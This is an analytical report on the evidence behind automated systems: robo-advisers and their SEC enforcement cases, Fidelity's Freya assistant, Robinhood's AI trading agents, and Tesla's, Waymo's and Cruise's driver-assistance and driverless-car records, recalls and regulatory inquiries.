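Rossi and Utkus followed more than 55,000 people who had managed their own money at Vanguard and joined its hybrid service between 2015 and 2017. The share of their wealth in index funds rose from 46% to 81%, and the share in cash fell from 19% to 2%. Their Sharpe ratio (expected return above that of a safe asset, divided by volatility) rose by 16.1%. Volatility fell by 15.8%, which alone would have raised the ratio by about 19%, but expected returns also fell slightly.

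The average annual cost of the clients' funds fell from 0.23% to 0.10%, but Vanguard charged most clients another 0.30% for advice. For a client with the median portfolio of about $408,000, the total cost would rise from roughly $940 to $1,630 a year. Rossi and Utkus estimate that clients saved six hours a year, which they value at $450, about two thirds of the extra cost. They call their results descriptive rather than causal because the clients chose to join. Utkus worked for Vanguard until 2020, and Rossi was an unpaid consultant there in order to use the data.

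*Automated Financial Management*, by Reher and Sun, reports larger gains, with Sharpe ratios about 40% higher for automated portfolios than for traditional ones. Their data on diversification came from an online tool that gave portfolio advice, and people who seek such advice may have had worse portfolios than most.

None of these studies compares a hybrid service with the same service without its human advisers. *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) provides the nearest evidence. It uses data from Vanguard, which assigned clients to advisers almost at random because assignment depended on each adviser's workload. In calm markets, clients assigned to an adviser with a record of keeping clients in the service were about 23% less likely to quit than those assigned to an adviser who lost more clients. Which adviser a client had made even more difference in turbulent markets.

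Human advisers cannot change the returns of the algorithm's portfolio, so Greig and colleagues attribute their effect on quitting to clients' feelings and beliefs about the algorithm. Good advisers reduced quitting by about 21% even among experienced clients, who had already seen how the algorithm performed, which suggests that many clients dislike dealing with software alone. Staying is probably good for a client who would otherwise sell everything in a crash, but it also earns fees for Vanguard, and the study does not measure whether clients who stayed ended up richer.

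### What the SEC found

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investment advisers, and automated advisers have the same duty as others to act in their clients' best interest. In November 2021, SEC staff published the results of their examinations of firms that give advice electronically. Nearly all the firms had received a letter listing deficiencies, according to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021).

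Many firms had not tested whether their software's advice matched clients' objectives. Some based the advice on questionnaires with only a few data points, and some did not periodically ask whether a client's circumstances had changed. Others were unclear about whether a human adviser was available, compulsory or restricted. The examiners also saw better practice, with some firms testing their algorithms at least every quarter and most limiting who could change the code.

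A deficiency letter does not prove that clients lost money, and many of the faults concerned policies, contracts and advertising. The law firm Dechert argued that some of the staff's expectations were too rigid for software-based services, and that the rules tend to treat the consistency of these services as a lack of individual attention. That is a fair point about paperwork, but it does not excuse a firm that never checks whether its algorithm works as intended.

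The SEC's three best-known cases involved different kinds of fault. Each firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

| Firm | Year | Payment | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront | 2018 | $250,000 | Disclosure, about a check that the firm did not carry out |
| Schwab | 2022 | $187 million, including a $135 million penalty | Business model and disclosure |
| Betterment | 2023 | $9 million | Software and disclosure |

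Wealthfront told clients in its tax-loss harvesting programme that it would monitor all their accounts for wash sales. The SEC (2018) found that it failed to do so for more than three years, and that wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the enrolled accounts.

Schwab charged no advisory fee for its robo-adviser. It put part of each client's money in cash at its own bank, lent out that cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid to clients. The cash share ranged from 6% to 29.4% between March 2015 and November 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*. If a client held 15% in cash and the other investments earned 5 percentage points more a year, the cash would cost the client 0.75% of the portfolio annually, two and a half times Vanguard's fee for advice.

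Schwab told clients that it used a disciplined method aimed at the best returns to decide how much cash their portfolios held. Its own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would make them less money for the same risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). The software did what Schwab wanted, so testing it for bugs would not have revealed the problem.

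Between 2016 and 2019, two coding errors stopped Betterment's software from harvesting tax losses for some clients. The firm also changed how often the software scanned accounts, and did not disclose the change or a programming constraint that affected certain clients. The SEC (2023) found that together these problems cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits across more than 25,000 accounts. That is an average of about $160 per account at most, which few clients would notice. A human adviser would probably not have noticed either, because a trade the software fails to make leaves nothing unusual on a statement.

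### Assistants that talk, and agents that trade

Conversational AI removes the fixed questionnaire, so a customer can ask about anything and the provider has to decide which questions the assistant may answer. Fidelity International, an investment firm, launched an assistant called Freya for its British retail customers in September 2025. Roberts notes that Freya tells users plainly that its responses are not advice. Fidelity reports that Freya supported more than 50,000 conversations before the firm extended it to members of workplace pensions in July 2026. Several automated checks apply to each answer, and staff monitor the conversations and take over when a customer needs a person.

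Fidelity next plans to let Freya use a customer's account balance, contributions and retirement date, with the customer's consent. Freya could then present investment choices that reflect the person's circumstances and attitude to risk. A robo-adviser's questionnaire collects much the same information for much the same purpose. UK rules treat a personal recommendation as regulated advice, so the more personal Freya's answers become, the harder it will be to justify saying they aren't advice. The number of conversations shows that people use Freya, but not how often its answers are wrong.

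Robinhood has gone much further. On 27 May 2026 it let customers connect their own AI agents to a separate brokerage account. These agents are programs that can carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, and at first they could trade only shares. Robinhood (2026) announced that options, cryptocurrency, futures and more would follow "soon", but gave no maximum error or loss rate that agents would have to meet first. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that options followed soon after, and that on 1 July the company confirmed cryptocurrency was next.

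At the end of September, Robinhood began offering built-in agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, who no longer needed technical skill to use one. A customer can tell an agent in plain English to buy $200 of Ford stock, or to look for opportunities overnight and trade on them. In four months, Robinhood had expanded both who could use agents and what the agents could do, while human approval of each trade was optional. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers had already opened more than 150,000 accounts for their own agents, and that agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day. If all of these came from about 150,000 accounts, each account averaged about 200 a day, far more than its owner could sensibly approve one by one.

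Early use was more cautious than those totals suggest. In July, The Information found that customers were largely experimenting with the accounts rather than replacing their main ones, and that some seemed to use agents mostly for research.

On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions about trading by agents to the SEC. They asked who is accountable when an agent causes a loss, and whether many agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades and amplify market swings. Ordinary robo-advice already makes portfolios more alike. In Rossi and Utkus's study, the middle 80% of clients held between 25% and 100% of their portfolios in shares before joining Vanguard's hybrid service, and between 40% and 85% afterwards. But software that checks a portfolio every quarter is much less likely to set off a sudden rush of trades than agents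 that trade all night.

Older institutions have kept tighter limits. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists neither Schwab nor Morgan Stanley's E*TRADE among the firms that offer trading by AI agents, and attributes their absence to fear of risk and unsettled regulation. Morgan Stanley uses AI to analyse a client's data, but a human adviser then speaks to the client. This keeps a person between the model and the customer's money, but smaller investors may not be able to afford it. Human advice is also becoming scarcer, with 110,000 US advisers expected to retire by 2034.

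### Does a "not advice" label limit anything?

A label can warn users and help define what the firm is responsible for, but it is much less likely to stop people from acting on an answer. More than a third of consumers turn to tools such as Claude and ChatGPT for guidance on investments, according to a McKinsey author Roberts interviewed. Fidelity cites "follow-up action" by customers as a sign of Freya's success.

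How easily people can act on an answer probably matters more than what the firm calls it. Rossi and Utkus cite an experiment in which very few German households followed the sound, unbiased advice they received. They conclude that advice works only when it is implemented automatically. If so, users of a chatbot that cannot trade have some protection, because they still have to log in somewhere else to place the order. An agent with access to a brokerage account removes that delay for both good and bad suggestions.

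Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that a customer who follows one is like someone who asked the internet or a friend. The comparison fails when the agent places the order itself. In its May announcement, Robinhood also told customers that it did not supervise or audit the outside agents they connected, and that they bore all the risk.

New York's proposed chatbot liability bill would let people sue the provider of a chatbot that poses as a licensed professional. Its sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, told Roberts that it would cover unlicensed financial advice, but only if the chatbot presented itself as a financial professional. A clear "not advice" label might therefore protect the provider even if the customer followed the chatbot's suggestions exactly. Robinhood's separate account protects the customer more directly, because an agent can use only the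 money deposited there, however the company labels the agent's suggestions.

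## Tesla: from highway driver assistance to cars without a driver

When Tesla introduced its driver assistance, the owner's manual described the roads it was meant for, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere. Over the next eleven years, Tesla extended its software from highways to city streets, and then to taxis with nobody at the wheel. It published many crash statistics during that time, but nearly all of them cover cars with a human supervising.

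### From Autopilot to the Cybercab

Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015. Mercedes, Audi and Volvo already sold cars that could keep their lane and their distance from the car ahead. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, presented automatic lane changes as Autopilot's advance over those systems, but cautioned that drivers still had to pay attention, according to the Associated Press (2023). Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. A more expensive option, Full Self-Driving (FSD), later added turns, traffic lights and the rest of city driving. FSD in a customer's car is driver assistance, and in 2024 Tesla added the word "Supervised" to its name.

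| Date | What Tesla allowed | Who could use it | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Autopilot, intended for highways | Owners of equipped cars | Driver |
| October 2020 | FSD on city streets, as a beta version | A small group of selected owners | Driver |
| October 2021 | The same | Owners with a top score for careful driving | Driver |
| November 2022 | The same | Any North American buyer of the option who asked | Driver |
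| June 2025 | Robotaxi rides in part of Austin, Texas | Invited passengers | Employee in the front passenger seat |
| January 2026 | Some Austin rides with no employee aboard | Passengers | Nobody in the car |
| 3 September 2026 | Commercial rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals | Passengers | Nobody in the car |

Tesla's 2021 driver score came closest to an evidence gate. The company rated owners on hard braking, close following and similar habits, and at first admitted only those with a perfect 100. It then lowered the threshold in steps and dropped it in November 2022. The score measured how carefully a person drove, which is relevant when that person has to catch the software's mistakes, but not how many mistakes the software made. Tesla set no public limit on those mistakes before it opened FSD to all buyers.

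The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected to the beta while the group using it was still small. The agency's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) described it as a test of highly automated driving on public roads with little oversight, even though Tesla stated in a disclaimer that the driver had to supervise.

### The road limit stayed in the manual

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot struck a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The road had a median, but also junctions and private driveways. Tesla's manual recommended Autopilot for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps and nothing crosses. But Autopilot worked on any road with adequate lane markings, and Tesla's software revision after the crash did not restrict it to the recommended roads.

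In its 2017 report on the crash, the NTSB pointed out that the car already used satellite positioning, map data and its camera to identify the type of road. Tesla also already limited Autopilot by speed and seat-belt use. It could therefore have limited Autopilot by road type too, which mattered because the system could not reliably detect crossing traffic. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

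The other five replied, and the NTSB judged their responses acceptable. Tesla had not formally replied by January 2020, when the board published *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. During another investigation, however, Tesla had argued that limits on operating conditions do not apply to Level 2 systems, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The company considered Autopilot safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver remained attentive.

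This argument has some logic. Ordinary cruise control also works on any road, and a driver who is watching can brake for a crossing truck. But the argument leaves the driver's attention as the only safeguard, and the Williston driver's record gave reason to doubt that this was enough. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. A hand on the wheel doesn't prove that a driver is watching, so the NTSB also recommended better ways to detect inattention.

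Tesla tightened the timing of its hands-off warnings and added a lockout for drivers who ignored too many. But on 1 March 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. The surrounding five miles had 34 side roads and driveways. The driver had switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact, at 69 miles per hour. At that speed, the first hands-off warning would have come after about 25 seconds, or nearly half a mile.

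The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. It said Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads contributed to the crash, as did inaction by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and it had asked NHTSA to find a way to verify that manufacturers enforce their own limits. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so and would act if it found a defect.

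NHTSA's first investigation of Autopilot, closed in January 2017, found no defect. NHTSA had calculated that the truck at Williston should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. It therefore focused on the driver, whereas the NTSB asked why the system had let him look away for so long. In 2021 the NTSB's chair again urged Tesla to restrict where Autopilot could operate, PBS reported. The NTSB's page of *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* marks several other recommendations as closed, but not the one on limiting use to suitable conditions.

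### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021, after 11 incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22002. Investigators examined 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 in detail, using video, data logs and crash recorders. They then reviewed another 510 from the following year, relying mainly on reports Tesla had to file under a federal order.

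| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
| FSD beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: cause unclear | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: Autopilot unrelated or not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
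| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA did not attribute all 956 crashes to Autopilot, and it excluded 377 of them. Its main concern was the 211 frontal crashes. In 109 of these, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 with ten seconds or more. Across 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), these drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks.

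These percentages cover only drivers who crashed, and drivers who were paying attention mostly avoided crashing, so they don't show what share of all Autopilot users look away. The crash review also did not establish whether Autopilot was more dangerous than driving by hand, because that requires comparable crash rates. But it does undermine Tesla's claim that the driver's attention makes a road limit unnecessary, because the car accepted drivers as attentive when they had not reacted to something in plain view.

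NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with permission to use the system almost anywhere. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, while rival systems paused and then resumed. NHTSA thought this discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the system too much. It concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

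Better monitoring has limits too. The engineer Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, says her research shows that people have little left to think about once a car takes over the steering. A driver can face the road with open eyes and still be "a million miles away", as she put it in an article published by Fortune (2024).

### The recall of 2 million cars

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States. The company accepted that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. Tesla sent the remedy as a software update, so owners did not have to bring their cars in.

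The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA later set out in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. In this mode, an accidental steering override also switched off cruise control, and the resulting slowdown made the change obvious.
- Away from highways, the car checked attention more strictly as it approached traffic lights or stop signs.
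- It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, the warnings became larger and moved closer to the driver's line of sight.

None of this confined Autosteer to highways. Tesla's recall page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, assured owners that the remedy did not disable the feature. Six years after the NTSB's recommendation, Tesla was supervising drivers more closely but still letting them use Autosteer on the wrong roads.

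On 25 April 2024, the day it published its analysis of the 956 crashes, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. Cars with the update had already had 20 crashes of the kinds NHTSA had investigated. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override. NHTSA also ran its own tests with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The one-pull setting was optional on cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it off even while moving. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had left other relevant software fixes out of the recall (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

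Twenty crashes in about four and a half months do not show that the update failed. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds in the year before September 2023, or about 18 a month. The later monthly figure is much lower, but many cars did not have the update yet and the count was preliminary. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update so it could compare crash rates.

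The inquiry appears to still be open in December 2026, with no published conclusion about the remedy. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or almost 99%, had received the update by January 2026, but this figure measures only how many cars have the software.

### Recalls and investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has dealt with the city-street software separately. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because FSD let them roll slowly through some stop signs, a behaviour the company had deliberately included. *Tesla's FSD Recall Impacts AV Industry* (Visnic, 2023) reports that a much larger recall in February 2023 covered all 362,758 Teslas with the FSD beta. The software could go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop fully at a stop sign or respond too slowly to a change in the speed limit. Tesla stopped adding new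 users until a fix was ready, but existing users could continue.

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million cars after four FSD crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. NHTSA (2026) lists six more incidents to examine and says the agency will assess how well the system detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras. If the system cannot detect this, it cannot enforce a limit on weather, even if Tesla has programmed one.

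In October 2025 the agency opened a separate investigation of 2.88 million cars over traffic violations with FSD in use. It had 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the reports, a Tesla ran a red light and collided with another vehicle.

Investigations can also end in Tesla's favour. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 cars because it had found little hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

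Outsiders often cannot judge the serious cases. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas had been standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. Journalists later identified three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or FSD reported as engaged, and again found details redacted (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). A system can be engaged without being at fault, and readers would need the redacted details to tell whether it was.

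### What Tesla's miles per crash compare

Tesla has published crash rates since 2018. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it. It put the rate for all US driving at one per 702,000 miles, about nine times the rate with Autopilot. As a measure of safety, this comparison has several problems, and not all of them favour Tesla.

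The definition of a crash is the most obvious. Tesla mainly counts crashes violent enough to fire an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or another explosive safety device. National crash figures come from police reports, which include many minor collisions. NHTSA found in EA22002 that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. If the national figure covers police-reported crashes of every severity, the rate for airbag crashes alone is about one per

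702,000 ÷ 0.18 = 3.9 million miles

and Autopilot's ninefold advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.6.

But that correction must be incomplete, because it would also imply that Teslas driven by hand have airbag crashes four times as often as the average car, which is hard to believe. Part of the explanation is that Tesla's definition includes seat-belt tensioners, which fire in some crashes where airbags don't, and another part is that a national total may count a two-car collision only once. A reliable ratio would require rebuilding both figures from the same kind of record. Tesla also misses some crashes, because a car can't report one if it has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

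Comparing Teslas with Teslas avoids most of these problems, and Autopilot still comes out more than six times better. Here the main difficulty is the roads. Suppose that cars crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million miles in cities, and that Autopilot makes no difference at all. If drivers do 95% of their Autopilot miles on highways but only 30% of their other miles, the rates per million miles are

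Autopilot: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.1

by hand: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 3 = 2.4

With these invented numbers, a useless system would look more than twice as safe, and real comparisons can be biased in the same way. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted Tesla's early figures for road type and drivers' ages, and much of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared. Comparisons with the national average also need to allow for the age of the cars, since Teslas are newer than most and have automatic emergency braking. Drivers may also take over when the road gets difficult, so some of the hardest miles count as manual driving.

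Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the impact. This window is a sensible precaution, but NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Of the 55 accidental-override crashes the agency studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override, so Tesla's rule could leave out up to 12.

In November 2025 Tesla began to publish separate figures for FSD, reporting one major collision per 5.1 million miles in North America, compared with a US average of one per 699,000. It helps that Tesla also reports minor collisions separately, but the company still holds the underlying crash records and mileage data. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes and miles driven with driver-assistance systems in a standard format, so that others could compare crash rates.

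### Are supervised miles evidence for driverless cars?

Tesla bases much of its case for driverless operation on the billions of miles its customers have driven with FSD, far more than any robotaxi company has driven in total. Those miles include rare events that a small test fleet might never encounter, and each time a driver intervenes, Tesla gets an example to learn from. The robotaxis use the same cameras as customers' cars and closely related software, so Tesla considers this experience directly relevant. Musk wrote in 2016 that regulators worldwide would probably want about 6 billion miles. In January 2026 he said safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Customers had driven a little over 7 billion miles with FSD by then, and the first Austin rides without a monitor began that same month.

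As training data, these miles are clearly valuable. As evidence of safety without a driver, they have the usual weakness of a supervised record, which reflects both the car and the human. Let e be the rate of serious errors, meaning those that would cause a major collision if nobody intervened, and let k be the share of them that drivers catch. The collision rate with supervision is then

c = e × (1 − k)

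Tesla publishes a figure for c but not for e or k. Very different systems could produce its rate of about one major collision per 5 million miles.

| Serious errors by the software | Share the driver catches | Collisions with a driver | Collisions without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 5 million miles | None | 1 per 5 million miles | 1 per 5 million miles |
| 1 per 1 million miles | 80% | 1 per 5 million miles | 1 per 1 million miles |
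| 1 per 100,000 miles | 98% | 1 per 5 million miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |

Without a driver, the system in the second row would still beat Tesla's figure for the US average, but the system in the third row would be seven times worse. More supervised miles would make c more precise but wouldn't show which row is correct. The value of k also doesn't stay constant. The NTSB warned in 2021 that people become complacent when automation works well for long periods, so drivers may catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves.

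The supervising driver can also cause collisions, which helps Tesla's argument. Drivers caused some of the crashes in EA22002 by switching off Autosteer without noticing, which can't happen in a car with no steering wheel. Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that investigators confirmed the override in July 2026. The formula above leaves out collisions that humans add, so the true rate without a driver could be lower than the supervised one. To show this, Tesla would need to work out what the car would have done in a large sample of interventions and let outsiders check the method.

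The Austin service provided more direct evidence, because the employee monitoring from the passenger seat could stop the car but not steer it. But there was much less of it. Tesla had reported about 250,000 robotaxi miles in Austin by October 2025, three months before it began removing the monitors. That is about a sixteenth of the 3.9 million injury-free miles that the RAND calculation requires to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Tesla announced no crash rate or other threshold that the cars had to meet first, whereas Waymo has published the method it uses to decide when its cars are ready.

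### The Cybercab and two open inquiries

Tesla designed the Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals. If a problem appears in a Model Y robotaxi, the company can put an employee back behind the wheel the next day. With the Cybercab, it would have to restrict where the cars go, add a monitor who can only stop the car, or take the cars off the road.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, without advance government approval. Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab meets all the federal safety standards that apply to it. Some federal standards are written for cars with mirrors and controls for a driver, but Tesla says the rules on manual controls do not cover the Cybercab. NHTSA is less convinced, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026). A manufacturer can ask for an exemption from a standard that its vehicle doesn't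 meet, but Tesla chose to certify the car instead.

On 3 September 2026, the day commercial service began, NHTSA opened an audit of the technical data behind the Cybercab's certification and of how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply. The notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimates the number of Cybercabs at 1,000, although only a few started carrying passengers that day. Tesla told the agency that it would gradually add vehicles and locations. The audit has not found a violation, and opening it did not stop the service. Even if the audit clears Tesla, it will provide little evidence of how well the car drives, because the standards in question concern equipment and crash protection.

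The other open inquiry does concern driving. On 23 September, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, where a lower limit applies at certain times. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. On 9 October, NHTSA opened a file to decide whether to grant the request for an investigation. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes or injuries. The allegation is plausible enough to check, particularly because a customer using FSD might slow the car by hand outside a school, and any such fault would then not show up in the collision statistics.

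A petition is only a request, however, and NHTSA has made no finding on this one. In early December it denied another, which blamed an electronic flaw for sudden acceleration in an estimated 2.2 million Teslas. The agency found no evidence that the alleged flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed (Lee-Jones, 2026, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*).

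## Waymo: driverless taxis on freeways

Waymo widened its service in the opposite order to Tesla. It removed the driver first, in a small area, and then added streets, cities and, in November 2025, freeways. By then it had published its method for deciding when its cars were ready, and they had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, nearly all on ordinary streets. But on freeways, the cars repeatedly drove into lanes closed for construction. California barred them from its freeways on 11 November 2026, and within a week Waymo had stopped freeway driving nationwide.

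### From test drivers to paying passengers

Waymo defines an ODD for its service, and the cars enforce it. Waymo owns the cars and its software plans every route, so a passenger cannot send a car down a road outside the ODD.

Waymo begins an expansion with trials on a closed course, then tests in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). At first a trained specialist sits behind the wheel. Then the cars carry employees with nobody driving, and finally the public. Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before the company offered freeway rides there, and employees began taking driverless freeway rides in Phoenix in early 2024. During employee rides, the only passengers exposed to the risk are people who know that the car is still on trial, but people outside the car, such as construction workers,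 face the same danger as they would if it carried the public.

Waymo also relied on simulation, because a test fleet rarely meets the worst situations. Its engineers took freeway scenarios and varied the conditions and the behaviour of the Waymo car and other road users, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The company also worked out procedures with the California Highway Patrol.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of the tests that Waymo runs before driverless service starts in a new ODD. Engineers collect scenarios with a risk of collision, run the proposed software through them in simulation, and score it on collisions and serious injuries. They compare it with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road, which is a stricter standard than an average driver. They also report how the new ODD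 differs from earlier ones, and which scenarios they carried over or created for it. This addresses the problem of evidence that doesn't transfer, provided that someone thinks of the right scenarios. However, the scoring would miss a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything, because that isn't a collision.

### Who decides that the cars are ready

Collision tests are only part of Waymo's readiness review. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. Waymo uses them to assess whether the system meets its requirements, performs well in the intended locations and keeps known risks under control, and whether the company can detect new risks once the cars are in service. The assessment relies on both numerical evidence and judgement.

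A Safety Framework Steering Committee and a Safety Board oversee the decision and check that the remaining risk stays within preset targets. A separate Field Safety Committee reviews incidents on the road and can restrict where the cars drive.

These gates require evidence, but all three bodies are internal to Waymo, and the announcement gives no numerical thresholds. An outsider can learn that Waymo judged its cars ready for freeways, but not by what margin they passed.

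### California's permits

California requires a company to earn three permissions from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV): testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Rules adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 miles at each test stage for cars and other light vehicles, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review it.

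No other state requires a set number of test miles, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and the law firm doubts that test miles prove much. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about one per 17,000 miles. Human drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles, based on RAND's figures. The mileage requirement can therefore screen out only very poor systems, and most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

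A company that later wants to expand its service needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation, and each modification brings further mileage and safety-case requirements, according to the law firm Covington (2026). This resembles the ETOPS steps, but ETOPS also sets a maximum failure rate.

Waymo's freeway service began before these rules took effect. The older system had the same three stages. According to San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, it already issued driverless permits for a particular area and set of conditions, which the operator identified. To carry passengers, companies also need permits from the California Public Utilities Commission, which build on the DMV's. The commission approved freeway driving by Waymo in March 2024, but Waymo waited about 20 months, much longer than its regulator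 required, before opening freeway rides to the public.

### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had already shown how quickly an expansion could end. On 10 August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

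On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a crash, but the software did not detect that she was under the car.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said the company had at first shown them video only up to the car's initial stop, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

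The rollback came 75 days after the August vote. It depended on officials finding out what had happened, and the company held the video. California's newer rules explicitly let the DMV impose narrower restrictions, such as limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather. In 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from freeways but let its city service continue.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Researchers have used crash reports and insurance claims to compare parts of this record with that of human drivers.

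| Evidence | Waymo miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 7.1 million | 80% |
| Crashes reported to police | 7.1 million | 55% |
| Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 56.7 million | 85% (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 56.7 million | 96% (87% to 99%) |
| Insurance claims for property damage | 25.3 million | 88% |
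| Insurance claims for bodily injury | 25.3 million | 92% |

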